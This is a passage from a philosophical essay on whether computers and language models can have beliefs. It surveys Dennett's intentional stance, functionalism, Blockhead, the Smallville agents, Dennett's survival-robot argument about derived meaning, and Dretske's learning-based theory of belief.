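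From the design stance, we predict what a computer will do by reading its program and assuming the machine will run it properly. This is also how we know an alarm clock will ring at seven, whatever is inside it. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

When you take the intentional stance toward a chess program, you assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and you work out what it would be rational for it to do. If your bishop is attacking its queen, you expect it to respond to the threat. You could be wrong, because the program may have a weakness or the position may have no single best move. But you'll often be right, and you may have no other practical way to predict its move.

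At that point, Dennett only defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to it, without claiming that chess computers really have beliefs. By 1981, however, he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

The case for this stronger claim rests on how we explain and predict what people and animals do, which is by attributing beliefs and desires to them. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without examining its brain. When a friend does something odd, we usually suppose that she is missing some information before we doubt that she is rational. If the success of this method is enough for the friend and the mouse to have beliefs, then a chess computer has them too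 when the method works on it.

Philosophers call this view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald, who developed the comparison between language models and libraries, think it is rational to give interpretationism at least some credence. They concluded that anyone who does, and who accepts that models can refer to new things, should become more confident that models have beliefs. Interpretationism also makes part of the dispute testable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, though this is not necessarily true of early models.

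McCarthy agreed with Dennett about why we attribute beliefs to machines, but thought Dennett had attributed too many beliefs to chess programs. He held that their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and that many of their weaknesses came from having almost no beliefs about chess in general. On this account, the program that kept bringing its queen out early could believe, in one position after another, that a queen move was best, without holding the general belief that one should get one's queen out early.

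### Belief as a causal role

According to interpretationists, a system with the right behaviour has beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. Functionalists think that what goes on inside matters, but not what the system is made of. Something is a brake because it slows a vehicle down, whether with rubber pads or a parachute. Functionalists think that a state is likewise a belief because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states.

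The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to make this precise. We collect the things that everyone knows about beliefs and desires, and replace the mental words with variables. For a dog's belief that there is food in its bowl, a very short version might be:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\;\bigl(C(\text{food seen in bowl},\,x)\;\wedge\;C(\text{no food for hours},\,y)\;\wedge\;C(x \text{ with } y,\ \text{trip to bowl})\bigr)$$

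Here $C(a,b)$ means that $a$ causes $b$. The formula does not contain the word "belief". If a state of the dog's brain fits the description of $x$, that state is the belief. A state of a robot dog could fit it too.

A serious version would need many more clauses, covering inference, mistakes, and what the dog does when it finds the bowl empty. The more clauses we include, the fewer machines will qualify. Some functionalists, called psychofunctionalists, would take the clauses from the science of human psychology. That could exclude a program that stores and uses information very differently from us. Critics call this chauvinistic, because it could also exclude intelligent aliens.

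### Language agents with a party to plan

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with language agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them observe, remember and plan. Each agent had a file of English sentences about what it had seen. The software used the model to pick out important and relevant memories, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day.

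One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on almost every theory they consider, such agents have beliefs and desires. According to one dispositional theory, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. The party planner had such dispositions. An interpretationist can add that we could make little sense of its long list of conversations without mentioning the party.

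More surprisingly, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agents also satisfy Fodor, who required inner representations and states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and behave roughly as common sense says beliefs and desires do. The sentences in an agent's file can be true or false, and they affect what it does next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the agents' "language of thought is English".

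They acknowledge that some theories of belief may exclude the agents. If believing something is partly a disposition to have certain conscious experiences, as Eric Schwitzgebel holds, then an agent without consciousness would be at best a borderline believer. A psychofunctionalist might also exclude the agents because they are organised so differently from us.

The agents have a stronger claim to beliefs than Dennett's sheikh, who owned an encyclopaedia he couldn't read, because their stored sentences guide what they do. But those sentences apparently get their meaning from English speakers, so the agents could literally have beliefs whose content comes from those speakers.

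It also matters that these programs are agents. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan pointed out that a bare language model doesn't do anything until someone builds it into a larger system. He thought that belief was tied to behaviour, and that speaking of belief becomes more appropriate, and needs fewer caveats, as we move from bare models to more sophisticated systems, though a simple chatbot still needs the caveats.

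### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't start from any theory of belief. They start from the observation that if you ask a chatbot for the capital of Spain, it understands the question and tells you that the capital is Madrid. Then they add a series of links between mental abilities:

1. Anything that understands a question in English knows what the words mean.
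2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. Anything that can choose its actions and answers to suit its goals can reason.

They conclude that a chatbot has all of these abilities. They claim only that each ability is good evidence for the next, not that it guarantees the next by definition. They respond to the objection that the chatbot answered the question without knowing the answer by arguing that we give students tests on the assumption that correct answers show knowledge.

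Defenders of this view have a good reply to the claim that a language model is "just autocomplete". A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is nothing more. They also point out that strange mistakes don't show that something has no mind, since small children make plenty of them.

But inferring beliefs from right answers needs more support. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls a similar argument "too simple to be persuasive". Even if a model's internal states represent the world, they might not be beliefs, because a false belief is defective, while other kinds of false representation need not be. For example, a model continuing a story about a man who is sure the earth is flat needs to represent what he will say next, and that representation isn't defective just because the earth is round.

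Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that the chatbot only seems to understand by arguing that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. They say we hardly ever credit a pavement with beliefs or fail to credit a dog with any, and they estimate our success rate at well over 99 per cent. They also say that ELIZA didn't fool anyone for long. In one exchange, a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program lost patience after four of its sentences.

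This impressive record comes from a world in which almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so it may not tell us much about machines trained on human writing. Cappelen and Dever consider whether we detect minds mainly by recognising people, and reply that we also readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But a story's author has usually already decided that the creature has a mind.

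### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to language models. A system quasi-believes something if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. The new terms keep much of the usefulness of talking about beliefs. Chalmers is only stipulating what "quasi-belief" means, but interpretationists would say that a system that meets his definition already has the belief.

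Suppose you tell a chatbot that one of your dinner guests is vegetarian, and it suggests a main course without meat. Two people who disagree about whether machines have beliefs can still agree that it quasi-believes the guest is vegetarian. They can then check whether it also avoids gelatine in the dessert. But the word is neutral only if nobody takes "it has a quasi-belief" to mean "it doesn't have a real one".

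Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. To him, the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like a matter of degree, and he thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has real beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

McCarthy's preference for short lists helps us decide what to ascribe to ELIZA. The program asks about your mother but makes very little use of what you tell it. We can account for nearly everything it does by saying that it turns your sentences into questions, so we gain nothing by adding a desire to know you better. But this doesn't address Congdon's other point, that if someone asks whether a chatbot really believes anything, telling her that it quasi-believes many things doesn't answer her question.

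### Is the standard too cheap?

The most common objection to McCarthy's and Dennett's views is that if thermostats have beliefs, having beliefs is nothing special. Searle thought this result refuted any theory that implied it.

McCarthy accepted the result and tried to make it less alarming. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), his version of the argument for general readers, he wrote that if thermostats were all we had to think about, we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief, just as we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we only thought about zero and one. But zero and one are still numbers, and they help show how the others work.

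The comparison is clever, but it has trouble meeting his own standard of legitimacy. If your neighbour believes that her room is too cold, you can expect her to say so if you ask, to look for a jumper, and to be pleased if someone shuts the window. If the thermostat believes it, you can expect only the heat to come on, which is not the same information. The thermostat seems to have a state that plays a small part of a belief's usual role, and whether to call it a belief is largely a choice about words.

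Others try to define belief in a way that excludes thermostats. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists like Dennett say that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Thermometers and thermostats fail this test because we can explain them perfectly well as artefacts. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses a similar test for whether a system is an agent that makes choices, and concludes that neither thermostats nor chess computers pass. A chess computer fails because it only follows a rule that takes it from each position to the next.

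Dennett and List reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of machine. List is right that such a rule exists, but Dennett's chess player can't use it, because working out what it implies about the next move would take far too long. So anyone who tests for beliefs by asking which explanation is better has to specify who it is better for, and it would be odd if whether a computer has beliefs depended on how fast someone else can calculate.

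### A giant lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, often nicknamed Blockhead, that poses a different problem. Its builders have thought out and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. When you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

Nobody could build it. Suppose that at each turn you could sensibly type any of a million different messages. After 20 turns, the number of possible conversations would be

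$$(10^6)^{20} = 10^{120}$$

which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$. But if someone tells us what belief *is*, the account should also give the right answer about machines that we can't build.

In conversation, Blockhead would be as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a person, so Dennett's stronger claim seems to make it a believer. It would probably pass McCarthy's tests too. An interpretationist can accept this or add a condition about what happens inside. Chalmers describes two versions of the project of working out someone's beliefs from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person, so Lewis's interpreter could look inside Blockhead and find the lookup table.

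Functionalists can deal with Blockhead more easily. Suppose you tell Blockhead that your sister has moved to Leeds, and ten minutes later ask which train to catch to see her. It names a train to Leeds, but only because a builder wrote that line for that exact conversation. Blockhead has no state about your sister that combines with other states to produce the answer. The builders did all the combining, so Blockhead is a clear example of Putnam's phonograph.

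Cappelen and Dever say that such cases don't affect their argument, because they are not functionalists and are only offering evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, a good conversation can be strong evidence of beliefs even if something without beliefs could in principle produce one.

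This works against Blockhead itself. The table wouldn't fit in the universe, so nothing we actually talk to can be one, and a language model must produce its answers some other way. But a sceptic has a more realistic way to explain those answers without crediting the model with beliefs, which is that the human beings who wrote the training text had plenty of their own. Cappelen and Dever would need to show that a model can't answer well just by drawing on the results of other people's thinking.

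### Is a useful description a true one?

A description can make good predictions and still be false. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere around the earth, even though no such sphere exists. Someone might accept everything McCarthy and Dennett say about how useful it is to attribute beliefs to machines and still conclude that machines only behave as though they had beliefs.

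Several of McCarthy's own reasons for attributing beliefs are open to this reply because they are facts about our limitations. We can't directly observe a program's current state, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

McCarthy also had a better reason for attributing beliefs to thermostats. He noted that the beliefs we attribute to them stay the same even when their mechanisms differ. One thermostat may measure temperature with a bending strip of metal, for example, and another with an electronic sensor. Someone who knew every detail of every thermostat but didn't notice what the thermostats had in common would still be missing something.

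List develops this sort of argument into a defence of realism. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, whereas Dennett treats it as what being an agent consists in. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains what we see, but gravity isn't just our habit of explaining things that way. List adds that a system can have several true descriptions at different levels. For example, a computer moves electric charge around and also runs a word processor.

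We can test whether the higher level affects an outcome by asking what would change that outcome. When List raises his arm to vote in a committee, his intention makes the difference. Without it, he wouldn't have raised his arm, and with it he would have done so even if some of his neurons had been in slightly different states. The party planner in Smallville is probably similar. If someone deleted the sentence about the party from its file, there would presumably be no party, but the party would probably go ahead if someone reworded the sentence and kept its meaning roughly the same.

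Navigators have a much weaker case for their sphere. Astronomy explains why their method works and shows that there is no sphere, whereas a complete account of the agent's software would still include a stored goal that guides its plans. The argument supports the claim that such states are real and that their content matters. But someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or caring about the truth, can accept all of this and call the states something other than beliefs.

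### Beliefs that a programmer typed in

Programs could literally have beliefs even if those beliefs came from their designers. McCarthy hoped to build a program that would store facts about the world as sentences in a logical language and decide what to do by drawing inferences from them. He thought a good account of belief should credit this program with believing the sentences its designers had put in, and that it would be embarrassing if an entirely different list of beliefs satisfied the account just as well.

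McCarthy's tests for a list of beliefs concern how a machine's states change, fit together and affect what it does, not who put the beliefs there. He thought one advantage of attributing beliefs to a program was that they would probably be close to what its designer had in mind, which makes the program easier to debug. Dennett also wrote that we can treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of their origin. Somebody likewise had to write the party into the Smallville agent's description before the agent could start inviting people.

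In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) answered the related objection that computers don't make decisions because the people who use them do. He thought this confused the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. American voters give one person the power to make presidential decisions, and in a sense they use the president to make them, but the president still decides. The comparison is less helpful for beliefs, because voters don't write the president's opinions. Still, Samuel's draughts program, not Samuel, looks a few moves ahead, compares the positions and picks one.

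POLITICS shows how the view applies to a program whose author supplied nearly all of its premises. Its user could switch it from conservative to liberal, and many of its supposed beliefs would change at once for a reason unrelated to the world. By McCarthy's tests, separate lists of beliefs for the conservative and the liberal are better than a single list that changes like that. Judged by the conservative list, the program running as a conservative really did believe that the Soviet Union would try to take the canal, partly because Carbonell had typed in that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world.

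## Whether having a designer rules out beliefs of one's own

Carbonell typed the premises into his program POLITICS, but he didn't get his own premises by having someone type them in. People who think a program's beliefs are borrowed usually have some such difference in mind. Dennett argued in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* that the difference is less fundamental than it seems. Most defenders of machine minds claim that a computer's states can have original aboutness, meaning aboutness that isn't derived from anything else, just as ours do. Dennett was willing to say that a computer's states have only derived aboutness, because he thought the same was true of ours.

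A remark by Jerry Fodor prompted Dennett to respond. In 1985 Dennett brought up a coin-operated machine as a simple case of something that can make a mistake. Fodor answered that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived aboutness.

### From an encyclopedia to Panama

Dennett and Haugeland describe a line of thought on which a computer's goals are really ours, and they call it persuasive but not really an argument. An encyclopedia's articles are about thousands of things only because people write and use them that way. If somebody loaded the text into a computer and turned the index into a system that answered typed questions, a naive user might think there was a person at the other end. On this view, the system would still be a tool, and its one goal, answering correctly, would really be ours. Making the goals less slavish doesn't seem to change this,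 since a chess computer that tries to beat us and hide its plans from us is still our toy.

Dennett uses a soft-drink vending machine moved from the United States to Panama to show what derived aboutness depends on. He asks exactly when the machine's state stops signalling American quarters and starts signalling quarter-balboas. Suppose the machine has a counter that nobody reset when it left America. If a customer puts in a quarter-balboa on its first day in Panama, does the machine correctly detect the local coin or mistake it for a quarter?

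He says it depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects the first one. If it arrived by accident, its state means nothing until somebody notices how useful it is and starts using it for that purpose. Nothing inside the machine, including the counter, makes a difference.

Hardly anyone objects to this account of vending machines, but philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to people. Dennett imagines a man called Jones, who looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes Jones to another planet, where there are no horses but there are "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell apart from horses. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Fodor and Searle hold that there is a fact about what Jones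 really thinks, even if nobody can find it out. Dennett thinks Jones is in the same position as the vending machine.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett supports this with a story. You want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on your distant descendants to care. You could put it in a fixed building, but somebody might decide to run a freeway through the site. So you build a giant robot to carry you around, find energy and keep out of danger.

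Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it must compete with their robots and sometimes form alliances with them. It needs to track its own states and be able to report them. Some of its projects may last a century and seem foolish to you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its life, and yours, for some other cause.

If we treat the robot as we treated the encyclopedia, all its states have only derived aboutness, because you built it to keep you alive. Dennett says the same reasoning applies to us. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes, which have lasted partly by building bodies that can do things like run from a lion. People may still pursue aims that don't help spread their genes, as they do when they use contraception, just as the robot's projects may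 diverge from yours. By this reasoning, our thoughts would get their aboutness from our genes, which Dennett calls the "Unmeant Meaners".

Genes are an odd source of meaning, since they can't think. Dennett's considered view is that meaning comes from the whole process of natural selection, or "Mother Nature". That process has no foresight and represents nothing, but it favours things for some reasons and not others. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they beat rhythmically. Just as the franchise-holder can adopt a machine as a detector of quarter-balboas, selection can establish an organ as a lung because it puts oxygen into the blood. Dennett concluded that a shopping list in your head is no more about groceries in its own right than a list on paper. He thought that if anything has original aboutness, natural selection does.

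The argument can be set out like this:

1. If people build something to serve their purposes, its states have only derived aboutness, however sophisticated it is.
2. Natural selection designs living things in whatever sense matters for that rule.
3. Nothing apart from this design settles what a living thing's states are about.
4. So human thoughts have only derived aboutness.

Dennett is showing what follows from his opponents' rule about things that people build. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can give up the rule, but then the survival robot may have thoughts of its own. Anyone who wants to keep the rule and still hold that human thought is original has to deny that natural selection designs in the relevant sense, or find something else that determines what we mean.

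It is easy to overlook the claim that nothing but selection settles what Jones means by "horse". Suppose selection designed Jones, but what he means by the word depends on his direct awareness of his own meaning. Then selection would have built a creature with original aboutness, much as an engineer can build a generator that makes its own electricity.

### Whether selection has purposes to hand on

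Searle thought the comparison with a designer got Darwin backwards. Darwin's great contribution, he wrote in 1992, was to take purpose out of biology, so evolution can't supply the standards by which a belief is true or false. Even the statement that hearts are *for* pumping blood depends, in his view, on the fact that we value life and survival. Without our values there would still be hearts and moving blood, but no functions. (One can reply that survival depends on pumping whether anyone values survival or not.)

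Fodor gave the objection its most detailed form. In *Deconstructing Dennett's Darwin* (1996), he argued that the way thoughts are about things is quite different from what Dennett's evolutionary account offers. His later paper *Against Darwinism* illustrates the problem with a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's pond, nearly all the small dark things that move are flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small dark things will catch the same prey, so selection will favour both equally. We therefore can't tell which of the two this frog aims at from the fact that selection favoured its ancestors.

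A human breeder has no such problem. Fodor imagines Granny, who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but Granny may not know or care about the roots. She selects zinnias *for* their price, because price is what she has in mind, and if buyers came to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would choose those. No one has anything in mind when natural selection occurs because, as Fodor points out, Mother Nature doesn't exist.

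Fodor considers whether laws of nature could take the place of Granny's intentions. From a law that fly-snappers always do better than speck-snappers, we could predict what would happen in a pond full of specks that weren't flies. But he doubts that such laws exist, because whether a trait helps an animal depends on its circumstances. Being green helps on a green background, and being big helps unless the animal has to hide. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, sums up part of Fodor's case as the claim that only minds can select.

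Dennett had answered an earlier version of this objection in *Granny versus mother nature*. Fodor had argued that nothing in natural selection represents anything, so no theory of aboutness could rest on it. Dennett replied that this missed the chief beauty of Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how meaning can arise by small steps from what has no meaning. He also thought that biologists could not easily reject his talk of Mother Nature while still saying that an eagle's wings are for flying, because saying so already accepts that wings spread for one reason rather than another.

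Dennett and Fodor returned to the subject in 2007, in an exchange that Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* quotes at length. Biologists call features that arise as by-products of others "spandrels", after the spaces left between arches. Dennett said that there can be by-products only if selection favoured the features they came with. Fodor answered that a building has an architect, who wanted the arches and got the spandrels as a result. He was asking how anyone could distinguish selected features from by-products where there is no architect.

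One of Fodor's own footnotes suggests how. It discusses a machine, described by the philosopher Elliott Sober, that sifts pebbles through round holes. All the round pebbles in the batch happen to be red, so only red pebbles get through. But the machine sorts by shape, since a round green pebble would have got through too. Fodor agrees, and says that the machine's structure determines what it sorts by, without any need for laws of selection. He doesn't think this saves Darwin's theory, because pebbles, unlike animals, don't compete.

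Competition does not seem to matter here. A heart that pumped silently would keep an animal alive, and one that thumped without pumping would not, whether or not the animal had rivals. This causal difference is enough to make it true that hearts spread because they pumped. So a process without a mind can favour something for one of its features and not for another that always comes with it. That answers Fodor's general claim, but it may not be enough to determine exactly what the frog is snapping at.

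### Whether history settles what a state means

Dennett holds that in hard cases there is no fact about what someone means. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas they have met so far is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, they call that glug too. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past or their habits picks out methane rather than gases of that general sort. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which of the two they meant, and so no fact about whether they made a mistake.

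Ruth Millikan agrees with him that an account of meaning should look to natural selection, but thinks that selection settles far more than he allows. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) says that the signal from a frog's eye to its tongue is about food rather than dark specks, because food helps the frog leave descendants and the specks play no part in that. She admits that it remains vague whether the signal is about a fly, nutrition, or certain proteins, and she doubts that any principle could remove the vagueness.

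But she thinks such problems don't spread from one case to others. Interpreting a person can be uncertain throughout, because we can often make sense of the same behaviour with different beliefs if we adjust the desires to match. Natural selection has no beliefs to adjust. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, but that doesn't make it doubtful what the peacock's eyes are for. Our ignorance of the past also doesn't make the past itself indefinite.

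Millikan's argument seems stronger. It is plausible that nobody could say exactly what "glug" meant, but much less plausible that the same is true of your belief that the stove is hot.

This matters less to the comparison with machines than one might expect, because "no further fact" can mean two things and the argument needs only the first. The first is that nothing beyond a thing's design and use settles what its states are about. The second, which Dennett also believed, is that even design and use leave the matter partly open. Once the franchise-holder has chosen the vending machine, its state signals a quarter-balboa definitely, yet it is still a textbook case of derived aboutness. If Millikan is right, our thoughts could be just as definite and still owe their meaning to selection.

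### Nanay on corkscrews and hearts

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) argues that Dennett misunderstood how natural selection works, and questions how much selection can explain.

Sober gives the example of an animal with two offspring. A mutation gives the daughter a useful trait, while the son lacks it and dies young. The daughter later has a child, who has the trait because the mutation arose in her mother and she inherited it. Her uncle's death seems to have nothing to do with it. On this view, selection only removes animals and explains nothing about the ones that remain.

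The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits when it is cumulative, so that each generation's changes build on those that earlier selection preserved. An eye needs many improvements, and the later ones would have had nothing to improve if the early ones had died out. Nanay doesn't settle this dispute, and says only that Dennett has to take a controversial side in it. He also allows that Dennett could talk about whole populations, since selection might explain why humans in general have minds like ours even if it can't explain why you do.

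His more original objection is that a feature isn't derived just because it has an outside cause. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its whiteness derives from his care. He thinks that when we call a computer's aboutness derived, we mean that the programmer's work is enough to explain it. Similarly, a designer's work is enough to give a corkscrew the function of opening bottles, even if it never opens one.

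Hearts are more complicated. Selection worked on your ancestors' hearts, and to conclude that your own heart has the function of pumping, we must assume that it is the same kind of thing as theirs. Nanay considers what could make it so:

- **Having the same function.** This is the usual answer, but function is what we were trying to explain, so the explanation would go in a circle.
- **Having the same form.** A fish's heart is built quite differently from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
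- **Coming from copies of the same genes.** An eagle's wing is related in this way to the foreleg of an ancient amphibian, but a wing is not a foreleg.

Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors doesn't save the appeal to genes. An eagle's eye also goes back to the amphibian's, and both are eyes. The difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing, but began to favour the forelimbs for something new. Explaining the difference this way relies on function again. He concludes that a computer's aboutness is derived in a sense in which ours isn't.

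The circle looks avoidable, because the history of your heart can be described as a series of causes, without mentioning functions or kinds. Your heart is the latest in a long line of copies, and recent members of that line helped their owners to leave descendants by pumping blood. If that history is not enough to give your heart a function, then Nanay's objection counts against every biologist who explains functions by selection, not only against Dennett.

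Nanay's standard for derived aboutness also has a problem with machines. The American designers' work was not enough to make the vending machine signal quarter-balboas, because somebody in Panama had to adopt the machine, yet that meaning is as derived as any. Nanay says his paper doesn't prove that computers can't think, or even that their aboutness is different from ours.

### Four conclusions about thought

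Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), point out that Dennett appears to want four different conclusions, and they argue that he establishes none of them about thoughts:

1. Humans lack original aboutness.
2. Humans have only derived aboutness.
3. There is no distinction between original and derived aboutness.
4. There is no such thing as original aboutness.

If there is no distinction between original and derived aboutness, it makes little sense to say that humans have only the derived sort. And if nothing has original aboutness, it is unclear where derived aboutness comes from. Dennett partly avoided this second problem by suggesting that natural selection has original aboutness, but that is a strange thing to attribute to a process that represents nothing.

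Adams and Aizawa also point out that human beings may be born with some representations, but genes make no use of them, so they are not representations for the genes. The people who put up road signs showing a leaping deer could already think about deer, whereas genes have never thought about anything.

Adams and Aizawa are open to the possibility that language came before thought. Perhaps a vervet monkey's alarm call meant that there was a predator overhead before any monkey had that thought, and thoughts somehow got their meaning from calls. But then the calls' meaning wouldn't have come from anything else. Meaning has to start somewhere, and Adams and Aizawa think it starts with thoughts.

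The most effective reply to Dennett seems to be that natural selection has no thoughts and, except figuratively, uses nothing. A human thought could therefore owe its existence and meaning entirely to selection and still have original aboutness, which requires only that its aboutness not come from anyone else's thoughts or uses. Dennett's story shows that original aboutness has a history and that a brain doesn't simply contain it the way a magnet contains iron, but it doesn't show that we got ours from somebody.

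According to Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they got their content. Menary infers that the distinction isn't important for understanding how thinking works. If so, a program that got its beliefs from people could reason with those beliefs just as well as a creature that got them some other way.

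### Programmers and evolution

Having a designer is not enough to make a program's beliefs borrowed. A rule that designed things have only borrowed beliefs would apply to us too if natural selection counts as a designer, or if we turned out to be artefacts, as Putnam suggested we might. Anyone who thinks that programs' beliefs are borrowed therefore has to say what is special about programmers. Adams and Aizawa's point about genes suggests that programmers are special because, unlike evolution, they can already think about the things their programs are about.

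This account fits POLITICS well. Carbonell could already think about the Soviet Union, and he chose a symbol to stand for it. Before that, the symbol had no connection to the Soviet Union. No one chose what the states of the human brain would stand for in this way.

The view that the designers' thoughts settle what a machine's signal is about works less well for the survival robot. Suppose the engineers gave the robot a ground-vibration sensor to warn it of earthquakes, then left it in a valley that never has them. For two hundred years the sensor has gone off only when road-builders approached with heavy machinery, and each time the robot has moved out of their way. If the engineers' thoughts settle what the signal is about, the robot has been wrong every time and has avoided the machinery only by luck. It seems at least as reasonable to say that the robot detects road-builders.

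Dennett would probably agree, because he didn't treat designers as the final authority even on ordinary artefacts. Someone may try to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight. In his view, it is usually better to look at what a thing is good at than to ask its maker.

The defender can say that the engineers intended more generally to protect the sleeper from whatever came along, including road-builders. But then much less is borrowed from the engineers, because they supplied only that general aim, and events in the valley determined which danger the signal was about.

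Programmers also differ from evolution in that they want things. Boden's argument about purposes relied on this difference, and Dennett's comparison doesn't remove it. The robot avoids road-builders because the sleeper wanted to see the 25th century. That would still be the reason if the sleeper died in 2150 and the robot carried on without noticing, because it would be following a dead person's wishes, as an executor does. The sleeper's wish to survive shows whose interests the robot serves. But the wish is the same whether the signal is about earthquakes or road-builders, so it can't by itself determine what the robot believes.

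Hand-written programs can also have tendencies their authors never thought of. Millikan discusses the chess program that brings its queen out early. If this habit follows logically from the program's design, she says, then the designers did design it to do that, although no instruction mentions it. The human digestive system is likewise designed to digest chocolate mousse, though selection never favoured it for that. The program's authors knew what a queen was, and the program may well have got that from them. But if none of them ever thought that the queen should come out early, the program can't have got that thought from them.

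## Whether learning makes a program's beliefs its own

The chess program does not learn from its games, so it will bring its queen out early in its thousandth game just as it did in its first, however many queens it has lost. A human beginner who kept losing her queen this way would eventually stop bringing it out early. Fred Dretske thought that learning of this kind gives an inner state a meaning of its own. If he was right, programs that learn may have a source of meaning that POLITICS and PARRY lacked.

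### A light, a bar and a thermostat

Dretske, in *Machines and the mental*, an address from 1985, drew a sharp contrast between people and computers. A person who lacks some skill can still belong to the society of rational agents, he held, but even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential. His 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes what a system needs in order to have beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates the theory with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. It works like this:

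1. Before training, some state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the light is on. It indicates the light, as smoke indicates fire, but it has no effect on bar pressing.
2. The rat presses the bar from time to time, and gets food if the light happens to be on.
3. The food strengthens the connection between that brain state and pressing.
4. The state now causes pressing because it indicates the light. Indicating the light has become its job, so it represents the light.

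Dretske counts the state as a belief, or at least a primitive version of one, because it also helps to control what the rat does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that a belief produces behaviour only together with a motivational state, which Dretske calls a desire. For example, a rat that has just eaten may see the light but ignore the bar.

Cold triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but this doesn't explain why the thermostat's metal strip controls the heater in the first place. It does so because an engineer knew that the strip bends with the temperature and connected it for that reason. What the strip indicates explains the wiring only through what the engineer knew, so people gave the strip its function. In the rat, by contrast, the light, the food and the rat's own presses made the connection, and the person who trained it need not have known anything about its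 brain.

Dretske's account is stricter than Millikan's, because a state that evolution connected to a behavior doesn't count as a belief. A moth may dive when it hears a bat, but nothing in that moth's life connected the sound to the dive. Dretske's bacterium didn't learn its response either.

A belief must be able to be false, and Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make room for error. Suppose a camera flash would have set off the rat's brain state during training, but nobody took a photograph. If a flash later makes the rat press the bar, the rat may have mistaken the flash for the light, or the state may have indicated "light or flash" all along. Dretske can answer that only the light ever helped the rat get food, but this leaves some of the same vagueness as saying that the frog's signal is about food and not dark specks. Godfrey-Smith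 (1992) argued in *Indication and adaptation* that combining correlation with function in Dretske's way doesn't produce representation, though he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

Lynne Rudder Baker made a different objection, that the theory is circular. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) defends the theory against this charge. The circularity seems avoidable at least in the rat's case, because the rat's brain state correlated with the light before that state had any function.

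### A copy with no past

If beliefs depend on learning, two creatures could be physically identical even though only one has beliefs. Donald Davidson gave the standard example in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and appears to carry on with his work. Davidson thought the copy couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean anything by its words.

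Many people find that hard to accept. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use the case to argue against any theory that makes content depend on history, whether an individual's learning or its ancestors' evolution. The swampman has neither, yet if he says he is thirsty and walks to the tap, we would naturally suppose that he believes there is water in it.

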